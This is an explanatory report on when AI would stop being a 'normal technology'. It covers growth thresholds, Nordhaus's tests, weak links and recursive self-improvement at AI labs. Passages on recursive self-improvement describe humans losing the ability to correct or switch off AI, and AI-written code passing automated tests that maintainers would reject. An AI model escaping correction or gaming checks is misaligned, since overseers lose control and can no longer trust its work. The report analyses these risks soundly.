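# When AI would stop being a normal technology: self-improving research and mass job loss as criteria

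## What it means to call AI a normal technology

Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. In late 2026, it is about two at one leading AI company. Unemployment in the United States is 4.0%, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026).

Some researchers consider AI a normal technology, meaning that it may matter as much as electricity did, but its effects spread at the pace of human institutions and people keep it under control. Others expect a break with all earlier technology, most often through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is then better at making further improvements. To decide which events would show that AI had stopped being a normal technology, we first need to know which features make a technology normal.

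### The thesis of April 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They intend the phrase as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool and consider it a mistake to picture it as a humanlike intelligence or a separate species. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, with people and organisations mostly in control. They recommend continuing to treat AI as a tool, which involves keeping control of it, making society resilient to accidents and misuse, and avoiding drastic measures that presuppose an uncontrollable superintelligence.

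A reader can accept the description and still doubt the prediction, which partly depends on people following the prescription. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, reduces the essay to a prediction and a choice. It predicts that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and it assumes that people will choose to stay in the loop. If companies stopped supervising their AI systems out of haste, AI might stop being normal even if the technology itself developed as expected.

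A technology can be normal in this sense however large its effects, and electricity and the internet both count. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that leads to further inventions. They still expect the pace of the transformation to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists other things that are normal for a new technology: financial bubbles, monopolies, a period of unsafe products before regulators catch up, arms races between attackers and defenders, and job losses, such as those in farming after the internal combustion engine. So a crash in AI shares or a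 wave of layoffs would not, on its own, count against the thesis that AI is a normal technology.

A breakthrough in the laboratory would not count against the thesis either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that a new advance should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 model should not have persuaded anyone of it. They call their claim very weak, almost a tautology, and deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. But if neither enormous effects nor enormous advances count against the thesis, it is unclear what would. The thesis is best read as a causal claim about how a capability turns into an effect on society and what slows it down on the way, and that claim could turn out to be false.

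### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The account draws on an older theory of how innovations spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck with the same title as the essay, Narayanan divides the process into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation.

Methods are new ways of building AI, such as large language models, and researchers track them with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Progress in methods slows when researchers crowd around the same idea and neglect others. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the AI community is worse than other sciences at finding new paradigms. A lack of new data also slows progress. Models have already learned much of what can be learned from the internet, and some of the most valuable remaining knowledge comes only from experiments on patients, firms or whole economies, and societies limit how fast these can be done.

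A method then has to become a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. This is difficult because a model may not do reliably what it is capable of doing, and users expect software to work every time. Test scores can also be a poor guide to usefulness at work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. Making a product reliable often takes experience in the field. The original essay contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human chess players after a few hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, whose developers needed more than two decades of repeatedly driving, collecting data and improving the system.

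In early adoption, individuals take time to learn what the product is good for, and in risky settings they have reason to be careful. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion, the gradual spread of actual use. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but they may not use it. They report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Both figures illustrate the difference between access and use, but they are old and reveal little about how large the gap is in 2026.

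Adaptation is the stage at which organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology. Economic indicators track it. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that it is the slowest stage, and gave business software as an example. If a prompt were enough to produce a complex program for a large firm, it would make little sense to sell one program to thousands of clients and force each to adapt its work to it. Developers would instead write software for each client on the spot. Narayanan expects that change to take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast models improve.

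The argument about each stage relies on the claim that many of the limits lie outside the AI system. An AI that improves its own design does not thereby amend a statute or retrain a hospital's staff. The claim seems right about adaptation, the last stage, which is probably the safest part of the thesis. It is less secure about the earlier stages, because a more capable model may well be more reliable and easier to learn to use, and could perhaps find a new paradigm that researchers following the crowd had missed.

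### Forty years from motor to assembly line

The usual example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop an entire room.

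Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. At first, most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts, so their factories were still laid out for steam. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, saw one motor turning 1,200 looms this way.

The large gains from electricity came once engineers gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that factories could then remove the heavy overhead shafts. Factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them, and managers could rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. But few owners would scrap a working plant to get these benefits. Cheap power also had to wait for large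 central stations and regional networks, which depended on changes in how governments regulated utilities.

Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to inputs of capital and labour grew by more than 5% a year over that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for some three decades. History News Network dates this increase to four decades after electricity first went on sale, which is where the figure of about 40 years comes from. The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

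The forty-year delay may not carry over to AI, partly because it might have been shorter or longer with other wages and laws. David and Wright give the surge of the 1920s a second cause, which is that mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages had risen 50 to 70% relative to prices in a decade, so firms had a strong reason to reorganise. AI might also help firms reorganise, which an electric motor could not do. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to an existing job, where earlier technologies forced people to rebuild the job around them, and that nimble startups or lightly regulated countries would then outcompete the rest. The history shows how much time reorganisation can take when people do all of it, so it is weaker evidence about a technology that could do some of it.

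### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. These three co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. A sixth author, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

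They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, act on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

Both camps base this agreement on bottlenecks. While AI can do only some tasks, the people who did them can probably switch to others, and the tasks AI cannot do limit overall progress. If AI did half the work of a research project instantly, the project would still go only twice as fast. Strong AGI would, by definition, be better than people at moving on to new tasks as old ones were automated, so it would remove the bottlenecks and leave people no work to switch to. Both camps therefore also agree that strong AGI would not be normal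 if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade.

AI 2027 adds a reservation in a footnote. It predicts that AI will stop being normal as it approaches strong AGI, and says this might happen somewhat earlier, especially if a long time passes between AI that matches top humans at most jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all. If that is right, the change has no single date, and anyone who waits for strong AGI before announcing it will be late.

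Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. A model that could run an office with digital records and written procedures might fail in one that depends on unrecorded habits, so whether it can do "everything people do" depends on the office as much as on the model. They therefore doubt that anyone can develop strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger. They think it would require a long period of interaction between AI and the world, and that the world would limit the pace. On this view, if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful, but if the same capability developed slowly, the framework might still hold.

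Despite this agreement, the two sides differ over what would cause the damage. AI 2027 attributes it to the capability itself, while Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to the capability arriving fast. They do not expect that to happen, because they think that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. When they wrote the essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively.

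The agreement gives little guidance on what to look for. It is hard to see how strong AGI, as defined, could be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people might not know whether AGI existed even after someone had built it. The two figures from late 2026 don't show which camp is right either. Research acceleration belongs to the first of the four stages and unemployment to the last. The normal-technology account would lead us to expect faster research with little change in employment, but AI 2027 predicts much the same until strong AGI is near.

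In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement (RSI). This condition does not mention AGI, and Narayanan did not accept that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The 2025 guide had already conceded in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves RSI.

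### Three ways to stop being normal

The thesis that AI is a normal technology includes claims about how fast change will happen, who will be in charge, and how people will spend their days. Any one of these claims could turn out to be false.

AI's pace would be abnormal if the last stage, adaptation, shrank from decades to a few years, so that the next change arrived before firms, courts and schools had absorbed the previous one. Faster research alone would not make the pace abnormal, because methods could improve twice or even ten times as fast while hospitals kept buying software at their usual speed. The later stages would have to shorten too, or AI would have to bypass them. Strong AGI might do that, since a firm could hire it much as it hires a person, without reorganizing first.

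Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring, failsafes and narrow permissions, even without solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. But in *When AI builds itself*, the company Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. AI would stop being normal in this respect once people could no longer correct it or switch it off when they wanted to. This could happen gradually, if a society handed decisions to AI one at a time for 50 years, each step sensible enough, and then found that it could not take them back.

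Calling AI a normal technology also implies that human work will still be needed. The Industrial Revolution automated most physical tasks without making workers unnecessary, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do the same for mental tasks. More and more jobs would consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. This would no longer hold if AI took over the new tasks as well and people who lost their jobs could not find comparable work elsewhere. Such mass displacement differs from the ordinary kind, in which workers move into other jobs, as farm hands did when they became factory workers.

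Pace, control and the need for human work can change separately, though they are not fully independent. A government might keep control of a very fast-moving technology, and human work might dwindle over a century without anyone losing control. But if most remaining jobs consist of supervising AI, a society that gives up control gives up those jobs too. Self-improving research bears mainly on pace and control, and mass job loss on the need for work, so people who disagree about which would stop AI being a normal technology may have different changes in mind.

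### Criterion, marker and threshold

This report distinguishes between criteria, markers and thresholds. A criterion is a condition that, if met, means AI is no longer a normal technology. A marker is an observation that counts as evidence that the criterion has been met, but does not itself meet it. A threshold is a value of the marker, set in advance, at which someone draws a conclusion or has to act.

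A smoke alarm illustrates the difference between a criterion, a marker and a threshold. The criterion is that the house is on fire. Smoke is only a marker, because burnt toast makes smoke without a fire, and a fire in a closed room may send no smoke to the hallway. The threshold is the density of smoke at which the alarm sounds, which the manufacturer sets in advance. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and a higher one would delay the warning of a real fire. The manufacturer can't work out where to set the threshold just from knowing what a fire is.

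The unemployment rate is a marker in this sense, but a fallible one. It fell in November 2026 partly because people left the labour market (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), and people who have given up looking for work do not count as unemployed. Research acceleration is also a marker, of a change of pace that may or may not reach the rest of society. Mass displacement is the criterion itself for someone who cares about the need for human work, but at most a marker for someone who cares about control.

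A threshold also depends on its use. A smoke alarm is enough evidence for a family to leave the house, but not for an insurer to pay for a new kitchen. Similarly, a government might reasonably start preparing for AI to stop being a normal technology when some marker is still far below the level at which a historian would say that AI had stopped being one.

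## Defining a transformative technology by its effect on growth

A historian looking back on whether AI had been a normal technology would probably start with its effect on output and living standards. Most definitions of transformative AI start there too, either comparing AI's effect with that of an earlier revolution or naming a rate of economic growth that AI would have to cause. A growth rate is practical because governments already publish it, so anyone can set a threshold in advance.

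### Comparisons with earlier revolutions

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was choosing priorities for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and wanted a term that did not depend on whether AI resembled a human mind.

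Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition. It could perform, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned over half of the world's total wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The condition about jobs concerns what AI can do, so a system could meet it before any employer had used it. Meeting it would therefore signal a transition that might still be years away.

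People tend to underestimate how large a change Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy later explained that readers confused it with the "fourth industrial revolution", a term that usually refers to something much smaller. Six measures of human well-being and power changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

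Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed three grades. All of them involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it had. They define the grades by what AI has the potential to do:

- Narrowly transformative AI could lead to such change "focused primarily in a specific domain or sector of society".
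- Transformative AI could lead to change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society". One key indicator is a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI meets the conditions for transformative AI and could also cause "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress and well-being", or reverse social trends that people had thought practically irreversible.

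Nuclear weapons are the model for the narrow grade because they permanently changed war and diplomacy but had much less effect on the rest of life. Electricity is the model for the middle grade. Losing it now would probably kill a great many people, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that it did not change measures of well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions reach the radical grade, and only they meet Karnofsky's definition, under which electricity would not count as transformative. This difference between definitions explains how Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can call advanced AI transformative and still expect it to be normal.

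Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so only radically transformative technologies could fall outside that category. But the radical grade is defined by the size of the change, regardless of how long it takes. The industrial revolution lasted about a century in Britain, and people stayed in charge throughout. If AI had equally large effects over an equally long period, it could be radically transformative and still normal. A definition that separates normal from abnormal technology therefore also needs to specify how fast the change happens.

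### Growth of 30% a year

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. World output currently grows by about 3% a year. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20 to 30% a year.

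An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. This takes about 23 years at 3%, a little over 7 years at 10%, and about 2 years and 8 months at 30%. In the time 3% growth takes to double output, 10% growth would multiply it by about 9 and 30% growth by about 470. Courts, schools and hospitals probably could not absorb changes on that scale at their usual speed, so sustained 30% growth would be very strong evidence that AI's pace was abnormal. Growth of 10% would be harder to interpret, because China grew at close to that rate for about three decades while it caught up with richer countries, though no country at the technological frontier has done so.

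The industrial revolution would not meet the 30% threshold. In the data Davidson uses, annual world growth first passed 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A 30% threshold therefore makes sense only if "comparable to the industrial revolution" means another tenfold increase in the growth rate.

Davidson attributes the long acceleration in growth to a feedback loop, in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily, at about 2% a year. AI that could replace workers and researchers might restore the loop, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is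 plausible but far from certain. In a survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but they received no information about how advanced AI might speed up growth.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to extrapolate from the last 150 years or the last 10,000. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will be transformative generally have more to do with how people read the history of technology than with the technology itself. If so, tests that do not require choosing a historical period first would help.

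### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus designed such tests before the current AI boom. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, worked out how ordinary economic statistics would change as growth approached that rate, and checked US data for those changes.

In his model, an economy produces output from labour and information capital, which means computers, software and the like. Output then grows at a weighted average of two rates:

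growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Effective capital is the amount of capital adjusted for its quality, and α is capital's share of income. Whether α rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on information capital as it gets cheaper. α then rises towards 1, and the economy's growth depends increasingly on this fast-improving input. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital takes a shrinking share, and slow-growing labour limits growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages also explode, even though workers' share of income falls to almost nothing.

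Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would also speed up growth. In data on 89 kinds of consumption going back to 1929, spending shifted away from those goods, though the effect was tiny. He considered this test less important than the six he then ran on production, because consumer demand alone cannot cause a singularity in the model.

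**Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1?** Nordhaus found that estimates clustered around 1 and called the result ambiguous. Newer evidence is less favourable to a singularity. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. But economists can only estimate the elasticity from machines that already exist. A machine that could do any job would be a much closer substitute for a worker than a loom or a spreadsheet is.

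**Is productivity growing faster and faster?** This is the model's most direct prediction, though Nordhaus warned that productivity could also accelerate for other reasons. He found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew fastest in the 1950s and by only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, so an investment boom should raise it, but the figures still don't show accelerating growth.

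Capital's share of income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income, which on that trend would happen in about 2100. The latest figures look more dramatic. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. This year is on track to be the only year since 1929 when workers received less than half.

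Over a longer period, this looks less like a break from the trend. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports a separate Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, on which labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 0.4 percentage points a year, close to the trend Nordhaus found before large language models existed. If it continued, capital's share would reach 80% shortly after 2100. However, labour's share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, and at that rate capital's share would reach 80% in about nine years. One quarter is far too short to establish a trend, but a few years of such falls would be hard to dismiss. Nordhaus also cautioned that the rise in capital's share was poorly understood, and that housing and mismeasurement might account for much of it.

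Nordhaus tested whether capital was growing ever faster relative to output. In the model it should, because information capital improves quickly and makes up a growing share of total capital. He found that the ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960, so this test was negative.

Nordhaus found that information capital was a rising share of all capital, mainly because of software and other intellectual property. But the share was rising so slowly that it would not reach 80% within a century.

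The AI boom bears on both of these tests. US business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment rose at 37.4%, while housing investment fell (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Information capital is therefore probably growing faster than output and other capital, and its share would look larger now than it did in 2017. Whether total capital is growing faster than output is harder to tell, because these figures count only new purchases, and chips go out of date quickly.

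Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was exploding in Silicon Valley and that economists had no good way to measure it. Nordhaus accepted that the statistics understated progress in some products, such as mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that used them would show productivity gains that their measured inputs could not explain. He found no broad gains of this kind up to 2014. Repeating the test would require industry-level data, but the overall productivity figure for 2026 gives no reason to expect a different result.

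Nordhaus judged two tests weakly positive and four negative or ambiguous, and concluded that a singularity was at least about a century away. Data from 2026 would strengthen the two positive results, but productivity, which matters most, has not accelerated. The tests are still a good model for choosing markers, because each follows from a stated theory and could have come out either way.

A serious limitation of the six statistics, however, is that a company could speed up its AI research several times over before any of them moved. This is because Nordhaus's model has no AI that does research. The economist Robin Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

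### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such bottlenecks weak links.

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much this matters. Suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution among tasks, output rises by a factor of

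(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI makes all cognitive work infinitely productive. They assume this work accounts for half of labour income, or a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by just under a fifth. Spread over ten years, that gain would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

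If they are right, growth cannot be a necessary condition for AI to stop being normal. AI could take over half of all paid work, measured by wages, and growth would still be far below 20 or 30%. The calculation probably understates the gain because it holds the rest of the economy fixed, ignoring what displaced workers might produce elsewhere. It is also very sensitive to σ. Automating cognitive work would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

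In a fuller model, Jones and Tonetti let automation spread through research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income only means that the model has broken down. The slower scenario is a bigger problem for using growth as a marker, because an economy that will eventually automate everything is indistinguishable for the next 75 years from one that never will.

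Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to their views on weak links. One reply is that Jones and Tonetti have the timing wrong. Jones has since presented a scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

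A more fundamental reply is that AI might eventually remove the weak links, as strong AGI would. In a scenario from Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build copies of themselves, at first doubling their number every year. They need no permits and put nobody out of work, so the usual bottlenecks do not apply. This is a good reason to doubt that weak links would hold growth back forever. But it assumes machines that can already do every essential task, so it is little help in predicting growth before then.

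Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner while delaying its benefits, because damage to one link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for growth, but it could help someone hack the financial system, and growth figures would not reveal that danger in advance.

### What growth figures miss, and what they count too early

Output statistics also measure free and new goods badly. If someone who used to pay for legal advice now gets equally good advice from a free chatbot, measured output falls. This matters a lot for detecting a small acceleration in growth, but much less for thresholds as high as Davidson's or Nordhaus's, because statisticians would have to miss nine tenths of the growth every year to record 20% as 2%.

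Delay is a more serious problem for a government that has to prepare, because productivity gains can come decades after a technology is introduced, as they did with the electric motor. Nordhaus was fairly relaxed about this because he expected income to shift away from workers slowly, with ample warning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are less confident and think radical change might arrive without milder change first. Nordhaus was extrapolating from slow trends, and that would be of little use if AI broke them.

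Growth can also rise before a technology is transformative. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. This is not extraordinary. The rate was 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% one quarter later and 0.2% at the end of that year, and Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026) gives 4.5% for the third quarter of 2023.

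Some of this growth came from building AI infrastructure. Gross domestic product includes spending on a data centre while it is being built, before it does any useful work. A boom in railways or office towers would raise growth in the same way. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the investment also held growth back in some ways, because chip imports reduced net exports and data centres displaced home building. Higher consumer spending, helped by tax cuts and refunds, also contributed to growth.

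Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, expects AI investment to slow and doubts that growth will stay this high in 2027. A slowdown in investment would make the growth figures easier to interpret. If growth stayed above 4% for several years after the building boom levelled off, and productivity accelerated, it would be much more likely that AI had changed how the economy produces things.

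## What recursive self-improvement means and when it sustains itself

The argument that AI could speed up its own development is sixty years old. Whether this feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He assumed that people could build such a machine. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned that the machine could design better machines than people can, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

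The premises imply that the machine would be a better designer than its makers, but not that an explosion would follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that one designs another that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the one before, as Good expected, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis". This is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Much of the present dispute is about whether this empirical claim is true.

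Good also treated design as pure thought, but AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, electricity and time however clever the researchers are. His argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone, so it doesn't cover the situation in late 2026, when AI does part of the research and people do the rest.

### Rival definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in 2007 for a "seed AI" that would understand and modify itself. Jack Clark of Anthropic now distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies starts to compound.

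Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) vary, as the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found when they co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a July 2026 note on the paper for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, they report that some people say RSI occurs whenever a model's abilities feed back into making better models, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or a process that runs without people. RSI has already begun by the loosest of these standards, since a model that helps to write training code is enough, but not by the strictest. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

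Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work and ask whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". This seems the better question, because a recursive process can still peter out.

### From delegated tasks to an explosion

The loose definitions can lead people to mistake evidence of weak feedback for evidence of strong feedback. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* charted how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, it does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise.

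*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached level 5. To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how each kind of task was being done, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the result depends partly on how accurately Claude models can assess Claude's role in the work.

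Some readers took the chart as a sign that superintelligence was near. Narayanan replied in a Substack note that task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are six different things, and that having one does not mean having the next.

Delegation is the most familiar of them. A researcher asks Claude to write the code for an experiment, reads the result and sends it back for changes. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. But handing over a task does not automate it if someone still has to check and repair the work. In March 2026 METR reported in its *Notes* that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems.

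A task is automated when nobody needs to do that checking. An AI might choose the settings for a training run, start the run, read the score and try again, all overnight. The other tasks in the research process then become the slowest part. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a company study with a similar finding, that the agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. Narayanan expects this to last because, although AI can take over any task people understand well enough to specify, people would still do the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is hard to formalise.

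Process automation would mean AI takes a project from an open question to a finding. Salvaggio describes a 2026 study that tested this by giving AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents did not see the papers, and the human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could engineer an experiment but were poor at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and starting over when an approach had failed. Narayanan's group has found similar weaknesses but does not base its argument on them, because newer models may soon overcome them.

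Even fully automated projects might not speed up the field. Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox" in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models may end up with the same ideas. Narayanan finds software the most telling precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

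AI progress can speed up without RSI. A company could buy more chips and improve its models sooner with no help from AI. It could also give all its researchers a coding assistant and get a single jump in speed, but if the next assistant is no better at research, the pace stays at its new level. RSI requires each improved model to contribute more than the last one did. It can still occur without an explosion if the gains shrink from one model to the next, as with Good's machines. Lambert (2026) takes roughly this view in *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

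Narayanan is right that none of these steps guarantees the next, but that is little evidence that any of them will fail, and they need not happen in order. No task at Anthropic was fully autonomous in August, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI caused most of that speedup, faster progress came before process automation, and even before much task automation in the strict sense.

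Narayanan thinks the remaining human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that people need enough points of oversight in the whole process, without having to take part in every task. This arrangement could break down under full RSI, so Narayanan considers a closed research loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

### Tuning a model and replacing a research community

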